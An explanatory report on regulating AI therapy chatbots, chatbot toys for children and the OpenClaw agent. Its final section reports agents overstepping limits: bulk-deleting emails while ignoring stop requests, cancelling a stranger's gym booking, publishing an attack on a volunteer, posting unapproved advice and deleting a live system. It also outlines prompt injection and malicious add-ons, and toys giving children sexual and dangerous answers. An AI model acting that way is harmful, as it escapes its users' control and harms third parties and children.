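The FDA's authority depends on what a company says its product is for. FDA (2025) slides give three examples. An app with daily motivational tips is not a medical device. The FDA chooses not to actively regulate an app that offers a "Skill of the Day" to people diagnosed with anxiety. An app that provides computerised behavioural therapy for a psychiatric disorder needs the agency's review. The FDA's separate guidance on wellness products, revised in January 2026, lets companies claim to help with stress management, but a product that claims to help treat an anxiety disorder does not count as a wellness product.

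Two chatbots can therefore answer the same message about panic attacks, but only the company that promised to treat panic attacks needs authorisation. More and more people ask general chatbots for mental-health advice, according to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI. Jacobson told Axios (*Tech firms, states look to rein in AI chatbots' mental health advice*, 2025) that the current rules give the leading chatbot companies no incentive to make their products safe for this use.

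These users may already have ChatGPT open for work or homework, and it can respond on almost any topic. A scripted therapy app would have trouble competing with that even if both products had the same safeguards, so users who choose ChatGPT may not be looking for fewer restrictions.

At least one startup shut down instead of loosening its limits. Lazzaro's *The creator of an AI therapy app shut it down* (2025) reports that Joe Braidwood, a technology executive, launched the therapy chatbot Yara in 2024 and closed it in 2025. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) quotes Braidwood as writing that when someone in crisis reaches out, "AI becomes dangerous. Not just inadequate. Dangerous". Founders have reason to say they closed on principle, so his account deserves some caution. If it is accurate, Yara closed over a risk that general chatbots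 also carry, and its users could still turn to those chatbots.

### What Illinois banned

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but they need the client's written consent to use it on recorded or transcribed sessions. They may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions or "detect emotions or mental states".

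The ban applies the rules for human therapists to software. The state chapter of the National Association of Social Workers, whose members provide therapy under licence, helped produce the law. New York's hotels likewise backed the law that restricted Airbnb. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department, said the aim was to ensure that only licensed therapists provide therapy.

The law's scope is less clear because it defines therapy as services provided "to diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and "improve" could cover a great deal. But it exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. Meditation apps such as Calm are not banned, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). The law professor Sara Gerke says in the Institute of Government and Public Affairs' *Q&A with Sara Gerke* that the law stops companies from marketing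 AI as a therapist, but patients can still use ChatGPT for similar conversations. On that reading, a startup breaks the law if it rents a provider's model and sells it as a therapist, but the provider can offer much the same conversation through its own general chatbot.

Two apps reacted in opposite ways, as Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*, reported for the Associated Press:

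- Ash, which its maker Slingshot AI had marketed as the first AI designed for therapy, blocked users in Illinois. A message asked them to email their legislators and complained that the law left "unregulated chatbots it intended to regulate free to cause harm".
- Earkick, whose chatbot looks like a cartoon panda, stayed. Its website had called the panda an "empathetic AI counselor", and the company changed this to "chatbot for self care".

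Ash has a commercial interest in the complaint, but Gerke, who doesn't sell an app, describes the same gap. Earkick's change shows how little protection a ban on labels may give. Its chief executive said that the app was never designed to prevent suicide and that nobody would call the police if a user mentioned self-harm, and new wording doesn't change that. It might make people rely on the panda less, which would be a benefit, but many users were calling it a therapist in reviews before the company did.

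The ban could also keep out better products. Jacobson's team at Dartmouth ran the first known randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot, Therabot, with people who had anxiety, depression or eating disorders. After eight weeks, those who used it had meaningfully milder symptoms than those who hadn't. Staff monitored every conversation and stepped in when a reply was harmful, so the result doesn't show that Therabot would be safe without supervision. Jacobson objects that Illinois gives developers no clear way to prove that an app works. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the law, argues that a shortage of therapists is no reason to give a chatbot to people with serious problems.

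No penalty under the Act had been publicly reported by November 2026, although the department may have opened investigations without announcing them. The maximum fine is $10,000 per violation, after a hearing, and the Act doesn't specify whether violations are counted by app, user or conversation. If the whole app counts as one violation, the fine is about 0.01% of the $93 million that Slingshot had raised by August 2025. If each user counts, a company with 1,000 users in Illinois could be fined $10 million. Gerke doubts that the fine will deter companies but notes that some apps left anyway. Small companies may well prefer leaving one state to risking a fine for every user.

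### What the FDA has done since

On 6 November 2025, the FDA held a public meeting of outside advisers to discuss generative AI mental-health devices. The chair, Ami Bhatt, said at the start that the meeting would not focus on widely available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The advisers therefore discussed products that companies might submit for review rather than the chatbots most people were using.

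FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records advice on the main example, an imaginary chatbot that a doctor prescribes to an adult with major depression who refuses therapy. The advisers said a clinician should first examine the patient and agree a plan in case the symptoms get worse. They also said the app should tell users that it is not a human therapist, and could connect them to help with a single tap. They wanted long, high-quality trials run by independent investigators, and thought that comparing users with people on a waiting list might not be good enough. They were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. Law360 reported that when FDA staff asked about prescribing such a chatbot to depressed children, Bhatt said, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say".

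Slingshot took a different position before the FDA than in its message to Illinois users. Its psychologist, Thomas Hull, argued that wellness chatbots such as Ash are low-risk and don't need overly prescriptive new rules. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research group, said that the distinction between wellness and treatment doesn't hold, because a vulnerable person can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Her objection is hard to answer for any chatbot that people talk to every day, because the company chooses the label before it knows who will use the product, and users don't stop using it when they get worse.

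The FDA has since opened a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies treat patients before their products are cleared. One of them, Limbic, will offer 20-minute phone therapy sessions with an AI voice, overseen by clinicians, to people on Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans (Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot*). The pilot gives a careful developer a supervised way to collect evidence on a generative product, which Woebot lacked.

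In August 2026 the agency also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices to request feedback (FDA, 2026). It proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Patients, doctors and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asks the FDA in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Most general chatbots would then stay outside the framework, however independently they act. By late September 2026 the FDA's list of AI devices had 1,614 entries, and none was a generative product for a mental-health condition.

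### Rules that could reach both kinds of product

Other states have followed Illinois, although President Trump warned states not to regulate AI (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. "Ban" is too strong a word for at least Tennessee's law, which only forbids advertising an AI system as a qualified mental-health professional, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey published by an app company. Utah allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and bars their makers from selling what users type.

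Laws on companion chatbots, which people use for companionship, take a more promising approach. Moen counts twelve in eleven states, led by New York and California. The laws require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI and to refer anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Both duties apply whether or not a company promises therapy, so the same law can cover a therapy app and a general chatbot if both meet its definition of a companion chatbot.

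| Measure | Chatbot sold as therapy | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| FDA device review | Needed if it claims to treat a disorder | Not needed without such a claim |
| Illinois therapy law | Banned unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy | Probably not covered |
| Companion-chatbot laws | Covered if it meets the state's definition | Covered if it meets the state's definition |
| Lawsuits over deception or harm | Possible | Under way against OpenAI |

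The companion laws, however, require little. A general chatbot that gives the notice and the crisis referral can keep operating in Illinois, while Ash can't operate there as a therapist even if it does both. OpenAI has its own rules for conversations with distressed users, but it can change them.

State lawsuits against OpenAI may reach further because they don't depend on whether it called ChatGPT a therapist. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". A judgment or settlement would bind only OpenAI, though other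 providers might change their products to avoid the same claims.

Pennsylvania has tried a different argument, suing Character.AI, a website where people talk to AI characters, under the state's licensing law over its "psychiatrist" characters (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*). The Consumer Federation of America had complained to regulators in every state in 2025 that characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio posed as licensed therapists, made up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. If Pennsylvania wins, a company could be liable for what its chatbot claims to be in conversation, even if its advertising never mentions therapy. The company might still avoid liability if its chatbot gave the same advice without claiming a licence.

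## Talking toys built on rented models

Some teddy bears can now hold open-ended conversations with children. The bear's software sends the child's words over the internet to a rented model and plays back the reply. In November 2025 OpenAI cut off the toy maker FoloToy, a day after a consumer group published sexual conversations with the company's bear. The bear was back on sale within two weeks and its replies had improved, but the suspension did not affect other companies' toys.

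### Three toys and a broken robot

The consumer group was the U.S. PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), which has published an annual report on dangerous toys for 40 years. PIRG researchers bought four chatbot toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). One, a $97 robot, couldn't stay connected to the internet, so the results cover only the other three.

The researchers asked each toy about dangerous household objects and about sex, drugs, violence and religion. They started with short exchanges, then held conversations of ten minutes to an hour, because chatbots' safeguards often weaken as a conversation goes on. OpenAI had acknowledged this problem in its own models that August. The researchers also told the toys they were leaving, to see whether the toys would try to keep them talking. They set the user's age to 5 on two toys, but FoloToy's bear, Kumma, had no age setting.

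| | Grok (Curio) | Miko 3 (Miko) | Kumma (FoloToy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price and advertised ages | $99, ages 3–12 | $199, ages 5–10 | $99, no ages given |
| Model | Unclear, but Curio may send data to OpenAI and Perplexity | Unclear | OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, with others on a menu |
| Dangerous objects it helped find | Plastic bags | Plastic bags, matches | Knives, pills, matches, plastic bags |
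| Adult topics, short exchange | Usually changed the subject | Usually suggested asking a grown-up | Gave some information, then changed the subject |
| Adult topics, long conversation | Kept refusing some topics, such as weapons | Forgot the conversation after a few prompts at most | Gave explicit sexual detail |
| When the user wanted to leave | Sometimes objected | Sometimes objected or played a music video | Said goodbye |

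Curio's Grok is a stuffed rocket and has no connection with the AI model of the same name.

Kumma gave its worst answers on GPT-4o. When a researcher mentioned "kink", the bear listed several kinds and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other conversations it brought up sexual role play between teachers and students on its own. The step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from a different model, Mistral Large, which customers could select in FoloToy's web portal. News coverage and a California senator's letter later mixed up which model had produced which answers.

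The testers were adults who sometimes tried hard to get a bad answer, and PIRG concedes that a child is unlikely to ask the same questions. It also calls its transcripts a sample because the toys answered the same question differently at different times. The tests therefore show what Kumma could say to a child, but they don't measure how often it would say it.

Kumma had weaker safeguards than Grok but cost the same, so FoloToy wasn't using them to offer a lower price. Few parents would choose a toy because it discusses sex. Carelessness explains Kumma's behaviour better than an attempt to win customers with fewer restrictions. Competition could still weaken other protections. PIRG noted that Miko 3's poor memory limited how far a conversation could drift but might also make the toy less engaging. A company that wants children to keep playing therefore has a reason to improve its toy's memory.

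### Suspended and back in ten days

PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025. The next day OpenAI confirmed that it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its policies, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught*. FoloToy had first said it would withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its toys and promised a company-wide safety audit.

On 24 November FoloToy announced that it was selling its toys again, after what it called a "full week of rigorous review". Landymore found in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that customers could by then choose GPT-5.1 Instant or GPT-5.1 Thinking, two of OpenAI's newest models, in the portal. Neither company answered when asked whether OpenAI had restored access, so the models' listing in the portal is the main evidence that it had.

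Some reports said that Kumma had meanwhile moved to Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. FoloToy's own account, *Building AI Toys for Families*, doesn't mention Coze and says only that the toys don't rely on any single model provider by default, so the move is unconfirmed. But FoloToy didn't need Coze to get around the suspension, because its portal already offered Mistral's model, which OpenAI couldn't switch off.

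FoloToy also says it paused sales voluntarily. No regulator required the pause, but the company had just lost access to the bear's default model, and its toys were getting very bad press a few weeks before Christmas.

When PIRG tested Kumma again in December, the bear no longer explained kinks or how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy quotes PIRG as calling it "better behaved". When PIRG tested it a year later, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats. FoloToy says it tightened its own content rules, but the change from GPT-4o to a newer model may account for much of the improvement.

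### What providers ask of toy makers

OpenAI told PIRG that nobody under 13 may use its models. Yet it lets other companies put those models in toys for much younger children, as long as the companies "keep minors safe" and don't expose them to sexual or violent content. OpenAI offers these companies tools for detecting harmful content and monitors its services for violations. PIRG couldn't tell whether toy makers have to use the tools.

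Google's written terms are stricter. They prohibit developers from using its Gemini models in any products for under-18s, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, which summarises a PIRG report from March 2026. PIRG found more than 20 toys that ran on OpenAI's models. It also found that Miko's robots and BubblePal, a device for stuffed animals, used Gemini despite Google's ban. This happened even though a complete ban should be easier to enforce than a rule about content, because the provider only has to know that the product is a children's toy.

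PIRG posed as a new developer to see what checks it would face, and built simulated teddy-bear chatbots on three major platforms. Each took less than 15 minutes, with little vetting. The test covered only sign-up, so a provider might still catch a bad product later through monitoring. But a partner bank is supposed to investigate a financial app before signing a contract with it, and 15 minutes is too short for much investigation.

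OpenAI could in principle have caught Kumma, since the bear's conversations on GPT-4o passed through its servers. It is not publicly known whether its monitoring had flagged any of them. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had bought a bear, talked to it for up to an hour and published the results. Such testing is hard to repeat across a market with more than 1,500 AI toy companies in China alone.

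### The second round of tests

PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report, and two failed badly, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The GoLabs AI Panda, a $120 stuffed toy, gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children as young as 3, told researchers where to find bleach and batteries. Both toys gave sexually explicit answers, and their filters became less reliable as conversations continued.

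Alilo's bunny had also failed PIRG's tests in 2025, and the company said then that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". FoloToy's bear improved after the company lost access to its model and stopped selling its toys. Two companies are too few to prove that the suspension caused the improvement, but Alilo's record gives reason to doubt that bad publicity alone is enough to get a toy fixed.

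Other toys had privacy problems. The Curio rocket and a robotic pet from Ropet listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on, and the pet took photographs even in a mode meant to prevent this. Miko 3 had improved. It objected less often when researchers ended a conversation, and parents could now turn off its chatbot, according to Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*.

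### Retailers pull the toys

Shops reacted to the 2026 report within days. By 20 November, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's had pulled the toys that PIRG flagged, according to *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026). The withdrawn toys included the GoLabs panda and the Alilo bunny, according to *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026).

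On 23 November more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling all chatbot toys aimed at under-16s until independent tests showed they were safe. The groups had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 while giving its age range as 16 to 18. Amazon first replied that sellers had to follow the law. Nine days later it had removed most children's chatbot toys, including dozens that PIRG and NBC News had identified in tests, according to *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026). Amazon also began requiring brands to get approval before selling AI toys.

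Amazon's removals went much further than OpenAI's suspension, covering at least eight brands regardless of which models their toys used. They were also less selective, since they included Miko, which says PIRG's 2026 report named it as having the most consistent safeguards. The child-safety group Fairplay found that Amazon had missed a few toys, and Amazon still sold AI companions for adults. Amazon hasn't explained what a brand must do to win approval, so it is unclear whether a careful toy maker can sell there again.

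eBay had not followed by 3 December. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Kid's AI Friend Was Delisted, Not Recalled*, a consultant's blog post dated four days later, says that eBay has since announced a worldwide ban on children's chatbot toys. Brinsa adds that neither company has said what happens to the toys it already sold. Those toys can keep talking for as long as their makers pay for a model.

In Britain, the campaign group Alliance 4 Children found at least 28 chatbot toys on sale with no evidence of safety testing. One was a plush bunny for toddlers that gave sexualised answers to an adult pretending to be a child. By 6 November 2026 the government was investigating the bunny, and Amazon was removing it after questions from a newspaper (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*). Three weeks later, 52 MPs called for all such toys to be taken off sale until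 their makers could prove them safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*). The head of Alliance 4 Children told Newsweek in early December that the government had the power to act but hadn't used it.

### California bans the toys until 2031

California's Senate Bill 867 became law in September 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, as printed in GovBuddy's *SB 867*, bans making, selling or exchanging "any toy that includes a companion chatbot", possessing one with intent to sell it, or offering one to a retailer. The ban expires on 1 January 2031. It covers toys for children under 16, according to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office.

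The ban's reach depends on the meaning of "companion chatbot", which California had defined in a chatbot law the year before. According to the California Legislature's *SB 1119*, an analysis of a related bill, a companion chatbot must adapt its replies to the user, sound human, and be able to meet the user's social needs. Meeting those needs includes having human-like traits and keeping up a relationship across conversations. The definition has several exemptions.

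The ban clearly covers a bear that calls itself a child's best friend and remembers yesterday's conversation, but it might not cover a toy that answers questions and then forgets them. PIRG found in 2025 that Miko 3 normally kept nothing from one prompt to the next, so a company could try to escape the ban by removing its toy's memory. That might make the toy safer, whereas Puff Bar's switch to synthetic nicotine did not make its vapes safer for teenagers. A company could also relabel a toy for ages 16 and up, as many Amazon listings already did, though a judge might look at who the toy was really for.

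The ban applies to people who make or sell toys, so OpenAI and Google don't appear to be directly liable for renting models to toy makers. Enforcement may depend on lawsuits. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 867* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, expected civil cases in which people could seek damages, legal fees and a court order to stop sales. A small company that ships toy bears from China through its own website would be harder to sue than a large retailer.

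According to California Legislature's *SB 867*, the children's charity Children Now sponsored the bill and the California Retailers Association opposed it. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* argues that the temporary ban only postpones the problem, because lawmakers will still have to write safety rules when it expires. It also objects that the bill would ban tutoring tools, though it was discussing a version that covered products for anyone under 18. Padilla, who wrote the bill, says the ban gives the state time to get the protections right.

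The objection about delay has some merit. Kumma became safer because FoloToy wanted to keep selling it, and under a full ban no toy maker can earn anything in California by fixing its product. But PIRG's tests cover only what a toy says in a few hours, so they can't show how years of talking to an artificial friend affect a small child. Those effects would still be unknown even if the toy had a better filter.

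New York's governor signed a similar law on 24 November 2026. It lasts five years, covers toys for children aged 12 and under, and takes effect on 22 February 2027.

### Which lever worked best

| Lever | Speed | Reach | How a toy maker can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's suspension | One day after PIRG's 2025 report, and apparently over within two weeks | One company's use of one provider's models | Use another provider's model |
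| Removal by retailers | Days for toys PIRG flagged in 2026, but more than a year after its first report for most others | Most children's chatbot toys in a given shop | Sell through its own website or a smaller marketplace |
| California's ban | More than 13 months after PIRG's first report | Every maker and seller in the state until 2031 | Change the toy's memory or age label, or ship from abroad |

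OpenAI acted fastest, and of the three measures, only its suspension was followed by a safer toy on the market. But the suspension was also the easiest to evade, and it depended on an outside group finding the problem. Providers could cover many more toys by checking every developer that signs up, but they have no public register like the one New York gives booking websites.

Retailers had the largest immediate effect on what families could buy, but their decision partly depended on the law. Amazon removed the toys a month before it would have had to stop selling many of them in California, and a separate policy for one large state would have been awkward to run. California's ban is slow and has gaps, but Amazon can't quietly drop it after Christmas as it could its own policy.

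### Mattel waits

Mattel, the American company behind Barbie and Fisher-Price, had tried a talking toy before. Hello Barbie, launched in 2015, sent children's speech to a server, which picked a reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. The doll couldn't improvise as Kumma did because its replies were scripted, but Mattel still withdrew it after a backlash over hacking and privacy.

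In June 2025 Mattel announced a partnership with OpenAI to make AI products based on its brands. It said the first products would not be for children under 13, and it had not announced any by that November, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025). In a January 2026 letter, California State Senator Padilla asked the two companies when the first product would appear and whether it would act as a friend. He also asked Mattel to confirm its chief executive's suggestion that it wasn't planning an AI Barbie.

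Mattel therefore delayed and chose older customers, although rivals were already selling chatbots to three-year-olds. In the last step of the feared sequence, the incumbent loosens its restrictions to keep up, but Mattel did the opposite. It had good reasons to wait that had little to do with those rivals, including its experience with Hello Barbie and OpenAI's own age limit. There is also no sign that small chatbot companies were taking enough of its sales to pressure it. One of them, Miko, included Mattel content in its paid subscription, and Miko 3 sometimes suggested that children open "Barbie Vlogger".

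The new laws apply equally to Mattel and the startups, but the age limit Mattel chose may no longer be enough to comply with all of them. A companion toy for 13-year-olds would be legal under New York's ban but illegal under California's.

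## OpenClaw: a lightly restricted agent and the products that answered it

An AI agent is a program that lets a model take actions, such as searching a mailbox and sending an email, as well as write replies. OpenClaw is a free agent that people install on their own computers and usually connect to a rented model. It had few limits on what it could do and became popular in early 2026. Unlike Mattel, which held back while startups sold talking toys, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Perplexity all released products that year that did some of the same work as OpenClaw. Their agents could do more than before, but the companies mostly promoted them as safe, often as safer than OpenClaw.

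### From a message to an action

Rudolph (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, gives an everyday example. Your brother texts to ask which iPad you bought for your father, and you tell OpenClaw to find out and reply to him. The central part of the software is the gateway, which runs on the user's computer and connects to apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, according to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026). The task would go roughly like this:

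1. The gateway sends your request to the model, along with the chat history and a list of tools the model may use.
2. The model replies with an instruction to use one of the tools, such as a search of your email for the receipt.
3. The gateway runs the search and returns the result to the model.
4. The model chooses the next tool, in this case one that messages your brother, and the cycle repeats until the model has finished.

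Like other tools, OpenClaw can edit files and run any command the computer accepts, but it can also start tasks on a schedule, with nobody present. The user chooses the model, and *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek among the providers. OpenClaw's developers and users, not the provider, decide what the model can do on the computer.

### Precautions left to the user

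Developers of agents can take a few standard precautions. They can isolate the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, so that its mistakes can't reach the rest of the computer. They can also limit which files, accounts and websites it can use, and require a person's approval before it acts.

OpenClaw supports all of these but leaves most of them switched off. As of September 2026, sandboxing was off by default and commands ran on the user's computer without prompts, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. The developers chose these defaults deliberately. OpenClaw's security guide calls the lack of prompts "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself", meaning that it makes the software more pleasant to use. The guide describes OpenClaw as "both a product and an experiment" and includes a much stricter configuration that users can copy.

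The defaults do limit who can give the agent orders. Its control panel normally accepts connections only from the same computer, and on most chat apps a stranger who messages the agent gets a pairing code instead of an answer, according to OpenClaw's *Security*. These limits don't protect against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent opens, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. The iPad errand requires the agent to read private data, see text from untrusted people and send messages out. The programmer Simon Willison warns that an agent with all three abilities is open to data theft.

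Requiring approval would stop many of these attacks, but it takes time. If an agent takes 300 steps a day and each approval takes ten seconds, its user would spend 50 minutes a day approving steps, and the agent would stall while the user slept. It is therefore plausible that this restriction would drive customers away from the incumbent, which is the first step of the feared sequence. In *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026), Georgetown University researcher Colin Shea-Blymyer says that more access makes such systems both more interesting and more dangerous.

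### Three months to 196,000 stars

The developer Peter Steinberger began the project on 24 November 2025 as a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages, and it had several names before it became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code and can star projects to bookmark them, OpenClaw had over 114,000 stars around the end of January and 196,000 by 15 February, when about 600 people had contributed code (Willison, 2026).

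Stars show interest, but many people who star a project never run it. Other agents had few users at the time compared with ChatGPT. Tech Brew's *The race to create the new, safer OpenClaw* reported in March that Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, had peaked at 2.8 million weekly users, while ChatGPT had 900 million. ChatGPT's browser agent had reportedly fallen below a million.

### What went wrong

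The best-known failure happened to Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 Yue asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until told. It began deleting emails in bulk and ignored messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Yue said the inbox was so large that the agent condensed its record of the conversation and lost the instruction to wait. An approval setting in the software should have held each command until Yue allowed it, even after the agent lost the instruction.

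Other failures came from the way people set OpenClaw up. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, found hundreds of its control panels open to the internet, according to Krebs on Security (2026). An outsider could use a misconfigured panel to read months of private messages and take the passwords and keys the agent used. O'Reilly also showed how easily an attacker could spread malicious code through ClawHub, a public library of OpenClaw add-ons. In a separate attack, someone exploited a weakness in the coding assistant Cline to tamper with one of its updates. The update installed OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent, giving the attacker an agent with full access to each machine.

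OpenClaw has also harmed people who didn't install it. In February an agent that appeared to be running on it published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had rejected its code, though a person may have told it to. In August Willison quoted another agent that had found a flaw in an Australian gym's booking website. It tested the flaw by cancelling someone else's place on a waiting list, which moved its own user up from fourth to third. That agent ran on Opus 4.6, a model rented from Anthropic, and Anthropic's training did not prevent the cancellation.

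These cases don't show how often OpenClaw fails. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email* (2026) covers more cases, drawn from 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub reports, but they come from people who had a security concern to discuss. It found that ordinary software weaknesses become more serious when a model with memory, passwords and tools can act on them. The posts and reports contained 543 suggested remedies of seven kinds, and no single remedy was enough. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) tested six such agents with 205 simulated attacks, because a model's refusals in conversation don't show what it will do with tools.

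### What the larger companies added

Anthropic had agents before OpenClaw was famous. It launched Claude Code, for programming, in 2025 and Cowork, which works directly with a user's files and tools, in January 2026. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* reports that interest in Cowork drew more people to OpenClaw. Cowork's access to files is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic was responding to OpenClaw.

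Anthropic's next features look more like a response to OpenClaw. Willison wrote in February that OpenClaw's main attractions were controlling a computer from a phone and running tasks on a schedule. That week Anthropic released Remote Control, which lets people direct Claude Code from a phone, and added scheduled tasks to Cowork. In March it released Dispatch, for starting Cowork tasks from a phone, and then let Claude operate a Mac's mouse, keyboard and screen.

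Anthropic kept tighter limits on some of these features than OpenClaw had. Willison had to approve every new action in Remote Control, and a setting that skips approvals elsewhere in Claude Code appeared to do nothing there. Cowork's scheduled tasks ran only while the computer was awake and the app was open. This limit was probably a technical shortcoming, since it doesn't make a task any safer once the task starts.

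Nvidia added restrictions to OpenClaw instead of building a rival. Its NemoClaw software, announced in March, runs OpenClaw in a sandbox. Nvidia's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026) lists the internet services the agent can reach by default. If the agent tries to reach anything else, the software blocks the attempt and asks the operator. The agent can write files in only two folders, according to Nvidia's *What Is the Best Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls*. The permitted services include ClawHub and Telegram, so a harmful add-on could still get in and private data could still leak.

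Perplexity already had Comet and an agent system called Perplexity Computer. In March it previewed Personal Computer, which runs on a Mac and can use local files, and presented the product as a more secure alternative to OpenClaw.

OpenAI took longer, launching its always-on agents, called dots, on 29 September. They can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud and works in the apps its user connects. Users set rules for what it can do alone, and a separate check runs before it acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

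| Product | Access to files | Acting unattended | Approval by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Anything the user's account can open | Yes | None for commands |
| Anthropic's Cowork, with scheduled tasks and Dispatch | The user's files | Yes, if the computer is awake and the app open | Every new action in the related Remote Control, for Claude Code |
| Nvidia's NemoClaw | Can write in two folders | Yes | Needed for internet services not on the list |
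| Perplexity's Personal Computer | Local files on a Mac | Not given in Axios' report | Not given in Axios' report |
| OpenAI's dots | The dot's own computer and connected apps | Yes | A separate check, plus the user's rules |

Most of this information comes from the companies, which have a reason to stress their precautions. The marketer Gael Breton called Dispatch "OpenClaw for grown-ups" and said it could do 90% of the work "in a 90% more secure way", but the percentages are a figure of speech.

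Agents inside large companies have also caused trouble. Meta confirmed to Axios that an in-house agent had posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. Someone followed the advice, and doing so gave staff access to sensitive company and customer data. Meta says there is no evidence that anyone looked at the data. At Amazon Web Services, a person gave an agent the wrong permissions, and the agent deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage. Permissions and approvals protect a company only if its staff configure them properly and the software enforces them.

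### OpenAI hires the creator

On 15 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it was hiring Steinberger. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said a foundation would run OpenClaw as an open-source project with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). OpenAI was already sponsoring the project, according to MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*.

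Steinberger said he wanted to build an agent that even his mother could use. In a post quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that this would need "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". His remark fits the way OpenAI later designed dots. But the less restricted product stayed on the market after he was hired, and an incumbent was helping to pay for it.

OpenAI also runs agents of this kind for its own work. It says on its developer blog that it uses sandboxes, automatic review of actions and a separate identity for each agent, so it didn't adopt OpenClaw's defaults.

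### Who could have stopped it

Meta and other AI firms restricted the use of OpenClaw over security fears in February 2026, according to a headline linked from Slashdot's *OpenClaw 2.0 Is Here, Ushering In the Era of 'Multiplayer' AI Coding* (2026). But by late March Meta had bought Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that a developer had built with OpenClaw. Ben Seri, a co-founder of the security company Zafran, told Goldman that businesses would be much slower than hobbyists to adopt a system whose only rule "is that it has no rules".

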